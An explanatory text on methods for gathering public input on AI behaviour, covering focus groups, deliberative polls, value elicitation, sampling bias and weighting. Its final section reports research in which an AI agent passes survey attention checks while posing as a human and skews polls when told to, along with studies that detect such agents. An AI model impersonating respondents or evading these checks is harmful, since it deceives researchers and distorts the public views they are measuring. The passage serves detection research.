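Each community had two 90-minute sessions, with four to six people in each. Beforehand, participants rated the conversations on a seven-point scale and could write down their reasons. A moderator then led a discussion of each conversation. After discussing a conversation, the participants rated it again without seeing one another's ratings. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second session.

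In one conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot said the user would probably qualify. When the user mentioned having worked as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot replied that the user was no longer underprivileged and so did not qualify. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell whether the user qualified and referred the user to someone who could. Another comment was that such a reply might put a person off higher education altogether.

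After the sessions, two researchers separately turned objections like these into provisional rules, then compared their lists and merged similar rules. Experts on each community checked that the wording was faithful to what participants had said. The final list had 38 rules, which Bergman and colleagues compared with the published rules for three language models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows what share of each list fell into some of their categories.

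| Kind of rule | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harming or harassing people | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Be impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Be humble and avoid assumptions | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be honest about being a machine and its abilities | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |

Participants wanted chatbots to be impartial partly because they expected biased answers to affect some cultures more than others. A person in a Latino group said it would be very strange if a chatbot introduced the United States by mentioning its gun violence and human rights record. Nearly all the communities also wanted chatbots to sound less certain about complicated social and political questions.

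The percentages are weak evidence of a difference in values. They count every rule equally, even though a single Llama 2 rule covers weapons, warfare, suicide and eating disorders. The Claude list also included rules on privacy and on machines seeking power that the STELA list did not, but the STELA participants had discussed only conversations about offensive speech.

The individual rules are more useful than the totals. One rule is that a chatbot should give several perspectives on social and political issues, but note clearly when one side has much stronger factual support. This would help with the conflict in the PRISM survey between people who wanted expert consensus on vaccines and people who wanted to hear every side. Another, from the Latino groups, is that a chatbot should not call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens". A developer could apply either rule more easily than the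 word "impartial".

### Robots that know when to keep quiet

In another case, the participants designed the machine themselves. Abbo and Belpaeme's *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* describes four focus groups on household robots, with 17 volunteers aged 15 to 29 from northern Italy. The researchers grouped people by age and education so that, for example, the 15-year-olds wouldn't have to speak in front of much older people.

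To start the conversation, participants put notes on a floor plan to show what a robot could do in each room. The facilitator then introduced the idea of a robot aware of values, such as one that shares only permitted information with guests, or a vacuum cleaner that goes quiet during an important phone call. Participants designed such a robot, discussed what could go wrong with it, and wrote an imaginary social media post about living with it.

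The participants produced 12 robot designs, sometimes in smaller teams. Most of the robots did housework, and companionship was important in only four. The participants' main fear was that the robot would break its rules and hurt someone, followed by worries about privacy. Many wanted the robot to process its data at home and send nothing to outside companies. They also cared about manners, such as how the robot would break bad news or whether it would knock before entering a room.

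The teams had several ideas about what the robot should do if two people gave it conflicting orders. Nine of the 12 wanted it to have an owner or administrator. Two suggested that it do nothing. One participant proposed that it ask for reasons. If one person tells it to clear the table and another tells it not to, the robot could ask why, learn that the second person wants another glass of water, and then decide whom to obey. A questionnaire that asked only whether a robot should obey its owner would have missed this idea.

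Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might conflict with their values, and so don't worry about it. But the participants quickly thought of some conflicts once the facilitator raised the subject. They may never have had a reason to think about such conflicts before, since none of the session's activities required them to have lived with such a robot.

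### Weaknesses of small discussions

If six people shared a 90-minute session equally, each would get at most 15 minutes to speak, but people rarely share the time equally. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, cite research showing that speaking time in groups often varies greatly with status and gender. A moderator can interrupt a talkative participant, but a shy one may still say little in front of strangers.

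People may also agree in public with things they privately reject. Suppose the first speaker in the hospital's group says that drinkers brought their illness on themselves, and two others agree. A former drinker may then keep quiet, and the group will look unanimous in the transcript. The private ratings in STELA are a sensible precaution because they at least let researchers see when someone calls a reply inappropriate in writing and then defends it in front of the group.

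The moderator can influence the results without meaning to. In the robot study, the moderator explained value awareness using the example of a robot that knows what to tell guests, and participants later listed knowing what to keep secret as one of their main requirements. They might have thought of it without the example. The researchers could test this by giving half the groups a different one.

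The people who write up the discussion influence the results too. When a STELA participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote a rule against being rude or judgemental to users. But the participant had objected to one reply, and might still want a chatbot to be blunt with a drunk user who plans to drive home. Other researchers might have written a narrower rule. Although the experts could check the wording, only the participant could say whether the rule went too far. Ideally, researchers should show participants the rules before publishing them.

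Finally, the numbers are small. Even if the 44 STELA participants had been a random sample of Americans, a result of 50% would have had a margin of error of about 15 points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/44) ≈ 0.148.

As Liscio and colleagues pointed out, small numbers are acceptable when the aim is to list considerations. A random group of 44 people would have a 90% chance of including at least one person with a view held by 5% of the population (1 − 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.90), and one person who speaks up is enough to put a consideration on the hospital's list. The same group could not reliably distinguish 45% support from 55%.

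This defence doesn't cover every claim that researchers make from focus groups. Abbo and Belpaeme's conclusion about what the public is aware of depends on how common that awareness is, which 17 young volunteers can't show. The participants also suggested that a robot should ask for reasons, and a designer can judge that idea on its merits without knowing how many people share it.

### Polling people before and after they talk

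A deliberative poll measures people's opinions before and after they discuss a subject. Organisers survey a sample of people and give them briefing material. The participants then discuss the subject in small groups, put questions to experts, and take the survey again. James Fishkin, who devised the method, leads the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University.

In October 2023, the lab ran such a poll with Meta on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They came from opt-in panels, whose members had volunteered to take surveys. Over a weekend, they discussed 38 proposals in small video groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet participants and intervened when people were rude. An advisory committee had checked the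 briefing material, which gave arguments for and against the proposals.

These were among the largest changes:

| View | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should not use past conversations without telling the user | United States | 35.7% | 51.8% |
| Chatbots should be humanlike | Spain | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role | United States | 42.7% | 58.3% |
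| Chatbots should say that they are chatbots in every reply | Spain | 21.6% | about 6% |

Before the discussion, American participants favoured using past conversations without telling the user by 43.7% to 35.7%. Afterwards, only 34.0% were in favour and a majority were opposed. A company that relied on an ordinary poll would have seen only the first result and adopted the practice.

Some of the changes came largely from people who had started without an opinion. The share of Americans answering "don't know" about chatbots with entertaining personalities fell from 23.5% to 12.9%, which could account for about two-thirds of the rise in support. The discussion may have led these people to form an opinion rather than change one.

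The totals also don't show how many people moved in each direction. Chang and colleagues write that 16% of Spanish participants changed their minds about humanlike chatbots, but 16 percentage points is only the net change. The total would have risen by the same amount if 25% had moved towards humanlike chatbots and 9% had moved away from them.

Other opinions barely changed. In each country, between 68% and 78% of participants initially wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romantic relationships, and between 73% and 78% wanted this afterwards. Chang and colleagues consider such results informative too, because people kept these opinions after hearing the arguments against them.

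The wording of the proposals often mattered more than the discussion. After deliberating, 18.8% of Spanish participants wanted chatbots to be as humanlike as possible even if users were not told, but 61.5% wanted this if users were told. This difference of nearly 43 points is much larger than any change in the table. If organisers had offered only one version, their picture of Spanish opinion would have depended heavily on which one they chose, however long people had talked.

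### Later rounds

Meta and Stanford have since repeated the exercise. In October 2024 they asked people in Nigeria, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India and South Africa about AI agents. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI that can record their surroundings (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Support for letting the wearer control when the AI processes and records rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Opposition to glasses that are always processing and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%.

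The results on who should make the rules are harder to interpret. After the discussion, 67.9% thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, following social norms, yet 64.5% opposed having no rules. At least 32% of participants must therefore have held both views. They may have counted social norms as rules, or they may have wanted a few laws and freedom otherwise, and a company designing the glasses would want to know which.

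Another forum that month brought in other companies, including Microsoft, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the 503 participants in India and the United States were comfortable with agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and more cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to letting agents act independently if, for example, users had to give final approval. This comes closer to answering the earlier question about an agent that finds a cheaper flight on the wrong day, and suggests that the agent should ask before it buys, although participants might make exceptions for small purchases.

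Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law about decision-making algorithms. The poll involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Such algorithms are more like the hospital's kidney tool than a chatbot.

### Better informed or merely persuaded

A company could treat the opinions people hold after a discussion as their considered views, or it could suspect that the organisers talked them into those views. The 2023 poll provides some evidence for each interpretation.

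The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or state something false as if it were true, rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States and by 7 in Brazil. The answers to the knowledge questions were all in the briefing material, so these gains show that people took in the material but aren't evidence that it was balanced.

People in all four countries also became more positive about AI's effect on their lives, as did people in the later rounds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists ten national results since 2023, and the positive share rose in every one, by between 1.1 percentage points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. Meta sells AI products and co-organised the events, so it's reasonable to ask whether the material or the choice of topics favoured AI. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People*,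 a commentary for the advertising trade, concluded that companies could benefit from teaching consumers about AI through advertising campaigns.

Some participants may have changed their views because they tried chatbots and liked them, not because the material was slanted. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys in 2023. Participants also became more aware of AI's faults. For example, the share of Americans who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. Spanish participants became more favourable to humanlike chatbots, while German participants became less so. If the material had simply led people to one answer, both countries should have moved in the same direction.

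A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys but had neither the briefing nor the discussion. Comparing them with the participants helps to rule out outside causes, such as a news story that changed everybody's opinion that month, but it can't separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the discussion. Organisers could do that by giving some people only the briefing. They could also give some groups briefing material written by critics of the company. If those groups reached similar opinions, the original material would be a less likely explanation for the change.

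Even then, the organisers would have shown only that the opinions rest on accurate information and don't depend on who wrote the briefing. They should also ask participants again some months later, since an opinion that doesn't last that long is a poor basis for a rule. As with Baum's argument about the wisdom of crowds, anyone who claims that the new opinion is morally better needs a standard that doesn't come from the participants.

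The company also decides what to do with the result. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forum as a complement to advice from experts and others, so participants advised Meta but did not make its decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned deliberative projects too, and Malkin and Alnemr examine the purpose, design and outcome of each.

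### An interview with a language model

A weekend of discussion is expensive, and few people have time for one. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to learn people's reasons in about 15 minutes. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans, a method they call moral graph elicitation.

Each participant chose one of three difficult messages to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent asked how to handle a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework. In the third, someone asked for a description of the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then asked the participant what a chatbot should consider when it replies.

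Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as something people pay attention to when they choose and care about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open, which is only a practical requirement, and that it suits an intimate conversation, which reflects a value. If a participant answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices the person had made and what had mattered in them. It then wrote a "values card", which the participant could edit. One participant wanted the chatbot to help the girl considering an abortion find more experienced people in her life who could give her perspective. Another wanted it to encourage her to make her own choice, without pushing an agenda.

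To compare the values, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. Their "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method that Google developed for ranking web pages. It gives a value a higher score if people consider it wiser than other values that also have high scores. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A simple vote count would put A and D level, with one arrow each. In a common version of PageRank, a value gets 0.15 to start with, plus 0.85 times the score of each value that points only to it. The scores are then:

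- B: 0.15
- A: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.28
- D: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39

D ranks first, though nobody compared it with B. This ranking makes sense only if people who consider D wiser than A, and A wiser than B, would also consider D wiser than B. The researchers' data supported this assumption for at least one such step, but they say the assumption needs more testing.

A possible advantage of the ranking is that relevant experience can count without anyone choosing the experts in advance. In a single but encouraging example, a value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from a woman who had considered an abortion herself, rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part. It slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes.

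About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. However, GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the cards and stories, and the researchers had told it to make each change from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A story about a strict parent who learns to listen makes listening seem wiser, but a skilled writer could probably make the opposite change seem wise too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. They could test for this by showing some participants the same two values in the opposite order.

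The method also avoids some disagreements without resolving them. A woman who believes abortion is murder and one who believes it is a right might both approve of helping the girl find good advice. This is useful for a chatbot that has to reply to the girl, but it would be less useful to a legislature, or to a hospital with one kidney to allocate, where people with conflicting views can't both get what they want.

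### Rules for chatbots that few people used

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) let communities write rules for their own chatbots. CIP's *Community Models* describes three of these communities: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian social media influencers, and people returning to society after long prison sentences. Members proposed principles online and voted on them. CIP identified groups of members who voted alike and kept only the principles that had strong support in every group. The resulting list, or constitution, guided the community's chatbot.

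CIP found that people often offered abstract values before concrete needs. They easily agreed that a chatbot should be fair or respectful, but had more trouble saying what it should do differently from existing ones. The former prisoners' constitution includes an example of a concrete need. Therapists employed by a parole department may tell parole agents what a client has said, so a chatbot that recommends talking to one of these therapists could get the client into trouble. The community therefore wanted the chatbot to recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. CIP doubts that a panel of outside experts would have thought of this.

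Members did not use the chatbots much. CIP thinks this is because people mostly use chatbots alone, for their own tasks, and can tell an ordinary chatbot what they want. It now thinks community rules are more useful for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as software that decides how urgently hospital patients need care. CIP's explanation is plausible, but people may also have stayed away because ChatGPT was a better product. Low use doesn't show that the rules were wrong.

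CIP suggests that future projects start with cases where existing chatbots fail a community. Bergman and colleagues did something similar when they showed participants borderline replies.

### Agents that speak for participants

Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested a way for people to take part in a discussion without being there. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf with other agents. The researchers recruited 746 Americans through a website for paid studies. Each of them went through three procedures in random order, on different topics in AI safety. In every procedure, the aim was to divide a budget among four priorities. For privacy, for example, these included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. The procedures were:

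- direct discussion, in which the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people;
- representation, in which an agent interviewed the participant and then joined the discussion in his or her place;
- a single AI, which interviewed the participant and drew up the budget without any discussion.

When participants compared the procedures, they gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, representation 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire that people filled in after each procedure. Representation closed about 58% (0.33/0.57) by the standardised differences from participants' comparison of the procedures, and 40% (0.08/0.20) by those from ratings during the procedures. On fairness, it closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining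 difference was small enough to be due to chance.

No participant discussed anything with another human, so the study can't show whether agents are a good substitute for a focus group or a deliberative poll. The researchers asked people to imagine the comparison, and their answers split evenly between agents and a discussion with other humans.

Agents also have some of the weaknesses of human groups. In an earlier trial of 1,000 discussions among agents representing invented people, the agents drafted written policies and always reached agreement at the earliest possible point. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces a choice. They then ran another 5,947 simulated discussions to see which agents had the most influence. They measured how close the group's budget came to what each represented person wanted:

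similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points).

If a person wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group decides on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later in the discussion. Of the five language models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave agents the most influence and Mistral Large the least. A person with a better model or more aggressive instructions could therefore have more say than others, much like a loud participant in a focus group. Organisers can limit this more easily than in a human group, for instance by giving everyone the same model and a fixed number of words. In the study with human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about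 this kind of manipulation, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent represented them. Some of this change would probably have happened without discussion, since people often answer differently when asked twice. But the gap is a reason to be careful about sending an agent. If the hospital's dialysis patient and the mother of small children both sent agents, the hospital would still learn what each wanted, but the patient would not have to answer the mother's questions, and neither woman would have the same chance to change her mind.

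## Whether the people asked represent the community

A hospital can run excellent focus groups and still hear from the wrong people. If only retired residents have time to attend, it will learn in detail what they think. Whether that matters depends on whose views the hospital wanted, so it first has to decide who belongs to the community.

### Naming the community

The hospital's community could be the patients on its waiting list, the residents of its town, or everyone who might donate a kidney. These groups overlap, but they would probably rank patients differently. For example, someone who has been on the list for six years has a reason to want waiting time to count.

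A company with a chatbot has more options for whom to ask, and most of them leave somebody out. Its users are the easiest to reach, but they don't include people who stopped using the chatbot because they disliked its answers, or people affected by what others do with it, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it to write an eviction notice. A national poll would include both groups. It would also include the roughly half of American adults who don't use chatbots, some of whom may have no opinion on how one should behave, and it would miss the company's users abroad. A world poll would leave nobody out in principle, but only about one respondent in twenty would be American, and no pollster has a list of the world's adults.

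Researchers sometimes define a community by the data available. Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, studied opinion on a proposed data centre and defined a community as an American county because the census publishes figures by county. This definition puts a family living next to the site in the same community as a family 30 miles away, but excludes a neighbour just across the county line, even if that neighbour shares a water supply with the data centre.

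### How pollsters choose respondents

Once the hospital has decided to poll the town's residents, it needs a sampling frame, the list from which a pollster draws respondents. It might use a register of addresses, but this will miss homeless people and some who have just moved in. The poll can't represent them, however well the hospital does everything else.

With random selection, everybody on the sampling frame has a known chance of being picked. The pollster doesn't need to know which characteristics matter, because chance tends to balance all of them, including ones that nobody thought to record. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough however large the pot, as long as the cook has stirred it well.

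People can refuse to take part. If a hospital picks 5,000 residents at random and 1,000 reply, those 1,000 have partly chosen themselves. They may still represent the community, but random selection no longer guarantees it.

Opt-in panels accept volunteers instead of selecting people at random, which is much cheaper. Their members tend to take more surveys than members of randomly selected panels, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*, and these professional respondents may differ from other people. Organisers often set quotas, such as a fixed number of women over 60. This makes the panel resemble the population in age and sex, but the women who fill the quota still come from the group that takes online surveys for money.

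Pollsters can also correct a lopsided sample afterwards by weighting it, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Suppose that half the town's adults are under 50, but only 200 of the hospital's 1,000 respondents are. Among the younger respondents 70% want to give parents of small children priority, and among the older ones 40% do. The raw result is 46% in favour. To restore the balance, the hospital counts each younger person 2.5 times (0.5/0.2) and each older person 0.625 times (0.5/0.8). The result becomes

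0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%,

so a minority has become a majority.

The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 200 people. Statisticians estimate the loss with

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The hospital's 1,000 interviews give it about as much information as a simple random sample of 640 people would (1,000²/1,562.5 = 640).

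Weighting works only if the younger people who replied think like the younger people who didn't. Parents of small children, for example, may have been too busy to reply. If 85% of all younger residents favour the priority but only 70% of those who replied do, the weighted result will still understate younger residents' support. The hospital could also weight by parenthood, since official statistics show how many residents have children. But no census records how much people trust hospitals or how interested they are in AI, and either could affect both who replies and what they say.

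Weighting can't correct for people who are missing from a poll entirely, because there are no answers to weight. An online poll about AI misses people who don't use the internet, whose views on AI may well be unusual. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, add that some groups have good reason to avoid researchers who exploited them in the past, and that discriminatory questions may drive others away. The members of these groups who do reply may be the most trusting, and giving their answers a large weight would then make the whole group look more trusting than it is.

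### Small minorities in a national poll

A poll that includes only a few members of a group gives a rough estimate of that group's views. If opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error under the formula given earlier, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 3 points for 1,000 people and about 14 points for 50.

A national poll of 1,000 people includes only about 50 members of a minority that makes up 5% of the population. If half of those 50 want a chatbot to avoid some subject, the true share in the minority could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The poll can be precise about the population as a whole even though researchers can learn very little from it about the people most affected by a rule about that subject. They can learn almost nothing about smaller groups. If one adult in 500 is on dialysis, for example, the poll will include about two dialysis patients.

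The pollster would need to enlarge the poll to 20,000 respondents to get a 3-point margin for the 5% minority. It is cheaper to interview about 950 extra members of the minority, report their answers separately, and give each of them a small weight in the national total so that they don't distort it. But the pollster needs a way to find them at random, which may not exist for a group such as former prisoners, though researchers could still recruit them for a focus group.

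Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys that their organisers described as nationally representative. The estimated smoking rate among Bangladeshi women was 1% in one survey and 6% in another, but the results did not differ in this way for the European majority. A health service using the higher figure would plan to help six times as many Bangladeshi women who smoke as one using the lower figure.

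### Two million volunteers

A poll of volunteers can have these problems however many people answer. If a company put a question about chatbots online and 2 million people responded, the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.07 percentage points, but that formula assumes the respondents were selected at random.

Meng worked out what happens without random selection. For any sample, the difference between the sample's average and the population's is exactly

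error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that took part, and σ measures how much people's answers vary. For a yes-or-no question σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 if the population is evenly divided. ρ is the correlation between taking part and holding the view, and is positive if people who hold the view are more likely to take part. The identity holds however people came to be in the sample, as long as they report their views truthfully.

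Suppose the population is 5 billion adults, evenly divided, and assume that ρ is 0.005. The share taking part is 2 million out of 5 billion, or 0.0004, so the error is

0.005 × √(0.9996/0.0004) × 0.5 ≈ 0.125.

The company would find 62.5% support for a view that half the world holds. A simple random sample of 16 people would typically be off by the same 12.5 percentage points, since 0.5/√16 = 0.125.

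In this example, a correlation as small as 0.005 means that 5 in every 10,000 people who hold the view volunteer, compared with 3 in every 10,000 who don't. An online quiz about AI could easily produce a difference this large, because enthusiasts are more likely to hear of it and people without internet access can't take part.

The figure of 0.005 is still an assumption, taken from Meng's analysis of the 2016 American presidential election. In a large survey, people who planned to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to say so, with a correlation of about −0.005. Meng calculated that with this correlation, self-reports from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

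When a smaller share of the population takes part, the same correlation implies a larger imbalance in who responds. In Meng's example, about 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of other voters would have reported their choice, a much smaller imbalance than 3 to 5. If the company's volunteers were only that unbalanced, ρ would be about 0.001 and the error about 2.5 points. The 2 million answers would then be about as accurate as 400 random ones. The company therefore has the equivalent of a very small poll or a useless one, depending on whether its volunteers match Meng's example in imbalance or in correlation.

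A company that polls volunteers can't tell from their answers whether they represent the community, because it has no answers from people who didn't take part. Election pollsters can measure their error when the votes are counted and use it to improve the next poll, but there is no such count for questions like how a chatbot should handle grief. The company could check the volunteers' answers by putting the same question to a good random sample, but that sample would already give it a better answer than the volunteers could.

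Increasing the size of a biased sample improves its accuracy very slowly. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a sample of 99% of the population would be almost free of error. But with a correlation of 0.05 between whether people respond and what they answer, responses from half of all eligible American voters, some 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

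Tahaei and colleagues repeat the criticism that most contributions to the Moral Machine came from North America, Europe and parts of South America, and very few from Africa. Meng stresses, though, that the same data can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Because the game varied its scenes at random, the results can show that a character's age affected players' choices, but they are much less reliable as an estimate of how many people worldwide would spare the child.

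### Who takes part in surveys about AI

Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that reported public surveys about AI, most of them from 2022 to January 2024. They included only surveys that aimed for a representative sample or a large reach.

Fourteen of the papers described their samples as representative. Another 28 either used random sampling or did not report how they sampled, and ten papers did not report where they found their respondents. The median study had 607 participants. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

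In 38 of the 44 papers, Tahaei and colleagues found no report that anyone had tested the questions before the survey began. They summarise this as a lack of feedback from participants on the design. Some researchers may have tested their questions without reporting it, so the number who didn't is probably lower than 38, but someone who wants to rely on the answers can't tell whether the questions were tested.

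The review covered academic papers and left out organisations such as Pew and Gallup, which usually describe their sampling in detail. Eleven of the papers had no author based in a country where the survey took place. This is only a rough sign of how well the researchers understood their respondents, because, as Tahaei and colleagues acknowledge, an author based elsewhere may have grown up in the country surveyed.

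Tahaei and colleagues were equally critical of their own work. In the summer of 2023 they ran a pilot survey about the benefits and risks of AI in Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They recruited 50 people in each country through Prolific, which supplies paid online participants, and kept 282 of the 300 responses. They point out that they could have advertised the result as a study "across six continents". But with 50 people per country, even a random sample would have had a margin of error of 14 percentage points, and this one was limited to people who were fluent in English and had signed up to take surveys, which excludes most of the population in Chile. Some participants still answered in other languages.

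Every participant received $5, which may have attracted different kinds of people in Chile and the United States because it is worth more in Chile. The researchers gave participants an email address for questions about the study, but nobody used it. Participants also had no way to see or correct how the researchers interpreted their answers.

### One question, different meanings

Even with a perfect sample in every country, people in different countries may understand the same question differently. The pilot asked participants to write down a "story" they had heard about AI. Before the survey, the researchers reviewed the questions with people who knew countries where none of the researchers had lived. They learned that in Japanese the word could suggest either a factual account or gossip. The researchers could therefore count more frightening stories in one country because people there thought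 they were being asked for rumours.

Poll results can also hide disagreement when people understand the same word differently. Suppose a hospital network asks people in two countries whether patients with dependants should have priority, and 70% in each country say yes. In one country, most people take "dependants" to mean small children, while in the other, most also include elderly parents. The network can't conclude that 70% support any particular rule. If it gives priority only to parents of small children, many people in the second country will feel that it ignored their answer.

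Two communities can seem to disagree because they understand a question differently. If 80% of people in one country and 40% in another say that an AI agent should stay under the user's control, the average of 60% doesn't describe either country. But the gap between them may come from the ambiguity of "control". If the first group only wants a right to cancel and the second is thinking of approving every step, both might be happy with an agent that asks before it spends a large sum.

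*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists equivalence across cultures among the problems that surveys still have despite efforts at translation. Tahaei and colleagues describe a dilemma behind this. Identical questions let researchers compare countries but may miss what matters locally. Questions written for each country fit better, but then researchers can't be sure that different answers reflect different values.

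As a precaution, pollsters can ask a few people in each country to explain a question in their own words before the survey begins. They can also have everybody judge the same described case. For example, they could describe an agent that buys a train ticket and gives its user an hour to cancel, then ask how much control the user has. If people in one country say "a great deal" and people in another say "very little", they are applying different standards for "control". The pollsters should then leave the word out and ask what the agent should do.

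### Survey answers written by AI

Pollsters also can no longer assume that a sensible answer came from a person. In the *PNAS* paper *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reported that an AI agent he had built passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the standard questions that surveys use to catch careless respondents and simple programs. It answered consistently as an invented person with a particular age, income and education. He also found that it could push a poll towards a chosen result if instructed to. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology to verify human participants exists and that only the will to use it is missing.

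His experiment showed what an agent can do, but it did not measure how many agents are answering surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he treated several kinds of AI use as one. A person may use a chatbot to help write an answer, or give an agent a link and let it fill in the whole questionnaire. It would be much harder for agents to join a panel by themselves, build a believable history and take survey after survey without the company noticing, and Westwood did not test that. *PNAS* rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is fair.

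Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one of two later studies that measured how common AI answers are. The study, which Prolific paid for, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI-generated, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The participants all had high approval ratings from earlier work. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool.

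Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, also gave their tests to 211 people in person, to see how often the tests would mistake a human for a machine. They then surveyed between 76 and 205 respondents from each of seven sources:

| Source of respondents | Share flagged as possible AI |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
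| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between the Prolific figure and the human one could be due to chance. The other figures are higher than in the study that Prolific funded, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues flagged anyone who failed any of five tests. That would include some people who looked up an answer or pasted in text. Very sophisticated agents could have escaped detection in both studies, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that there are many. Only one agent passed their tests every time. Its designer knew all of the tests, and it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1.

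The effect on a poll depends on how different the machines' answers are. If 10% of responses come from AI, people are evenly divided on a question and the AI says yes 90% of the time, the poll will show

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%.

A larger sample doesn't reduce this error. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, flagged respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did. Removing them brought the Mechanical Turk average close to the average for people tested in person. However, some of the flagged respondents may use AI for surveys and honestly see nothing wrong with it.

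AI-generated answers are especially bad in a poll about how chatbots should behave, because the company could end up training its model on another model's opinions. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, remark that an AI agent can answer questions about shampoo fluently without ever having used any. It could answer questions about waiting for a kidney transplant just as fluently, also without having had the experience.

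Help from chatbots is probably a bigger problem than fully automatic answers, at least for open-ended questions. Westwood cites a 2024 finding that 34.3% of respondents in a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer such questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may only have been translating the question or checking their spelling, but organisers can't tell whether a well-phrased reason came from the participant.

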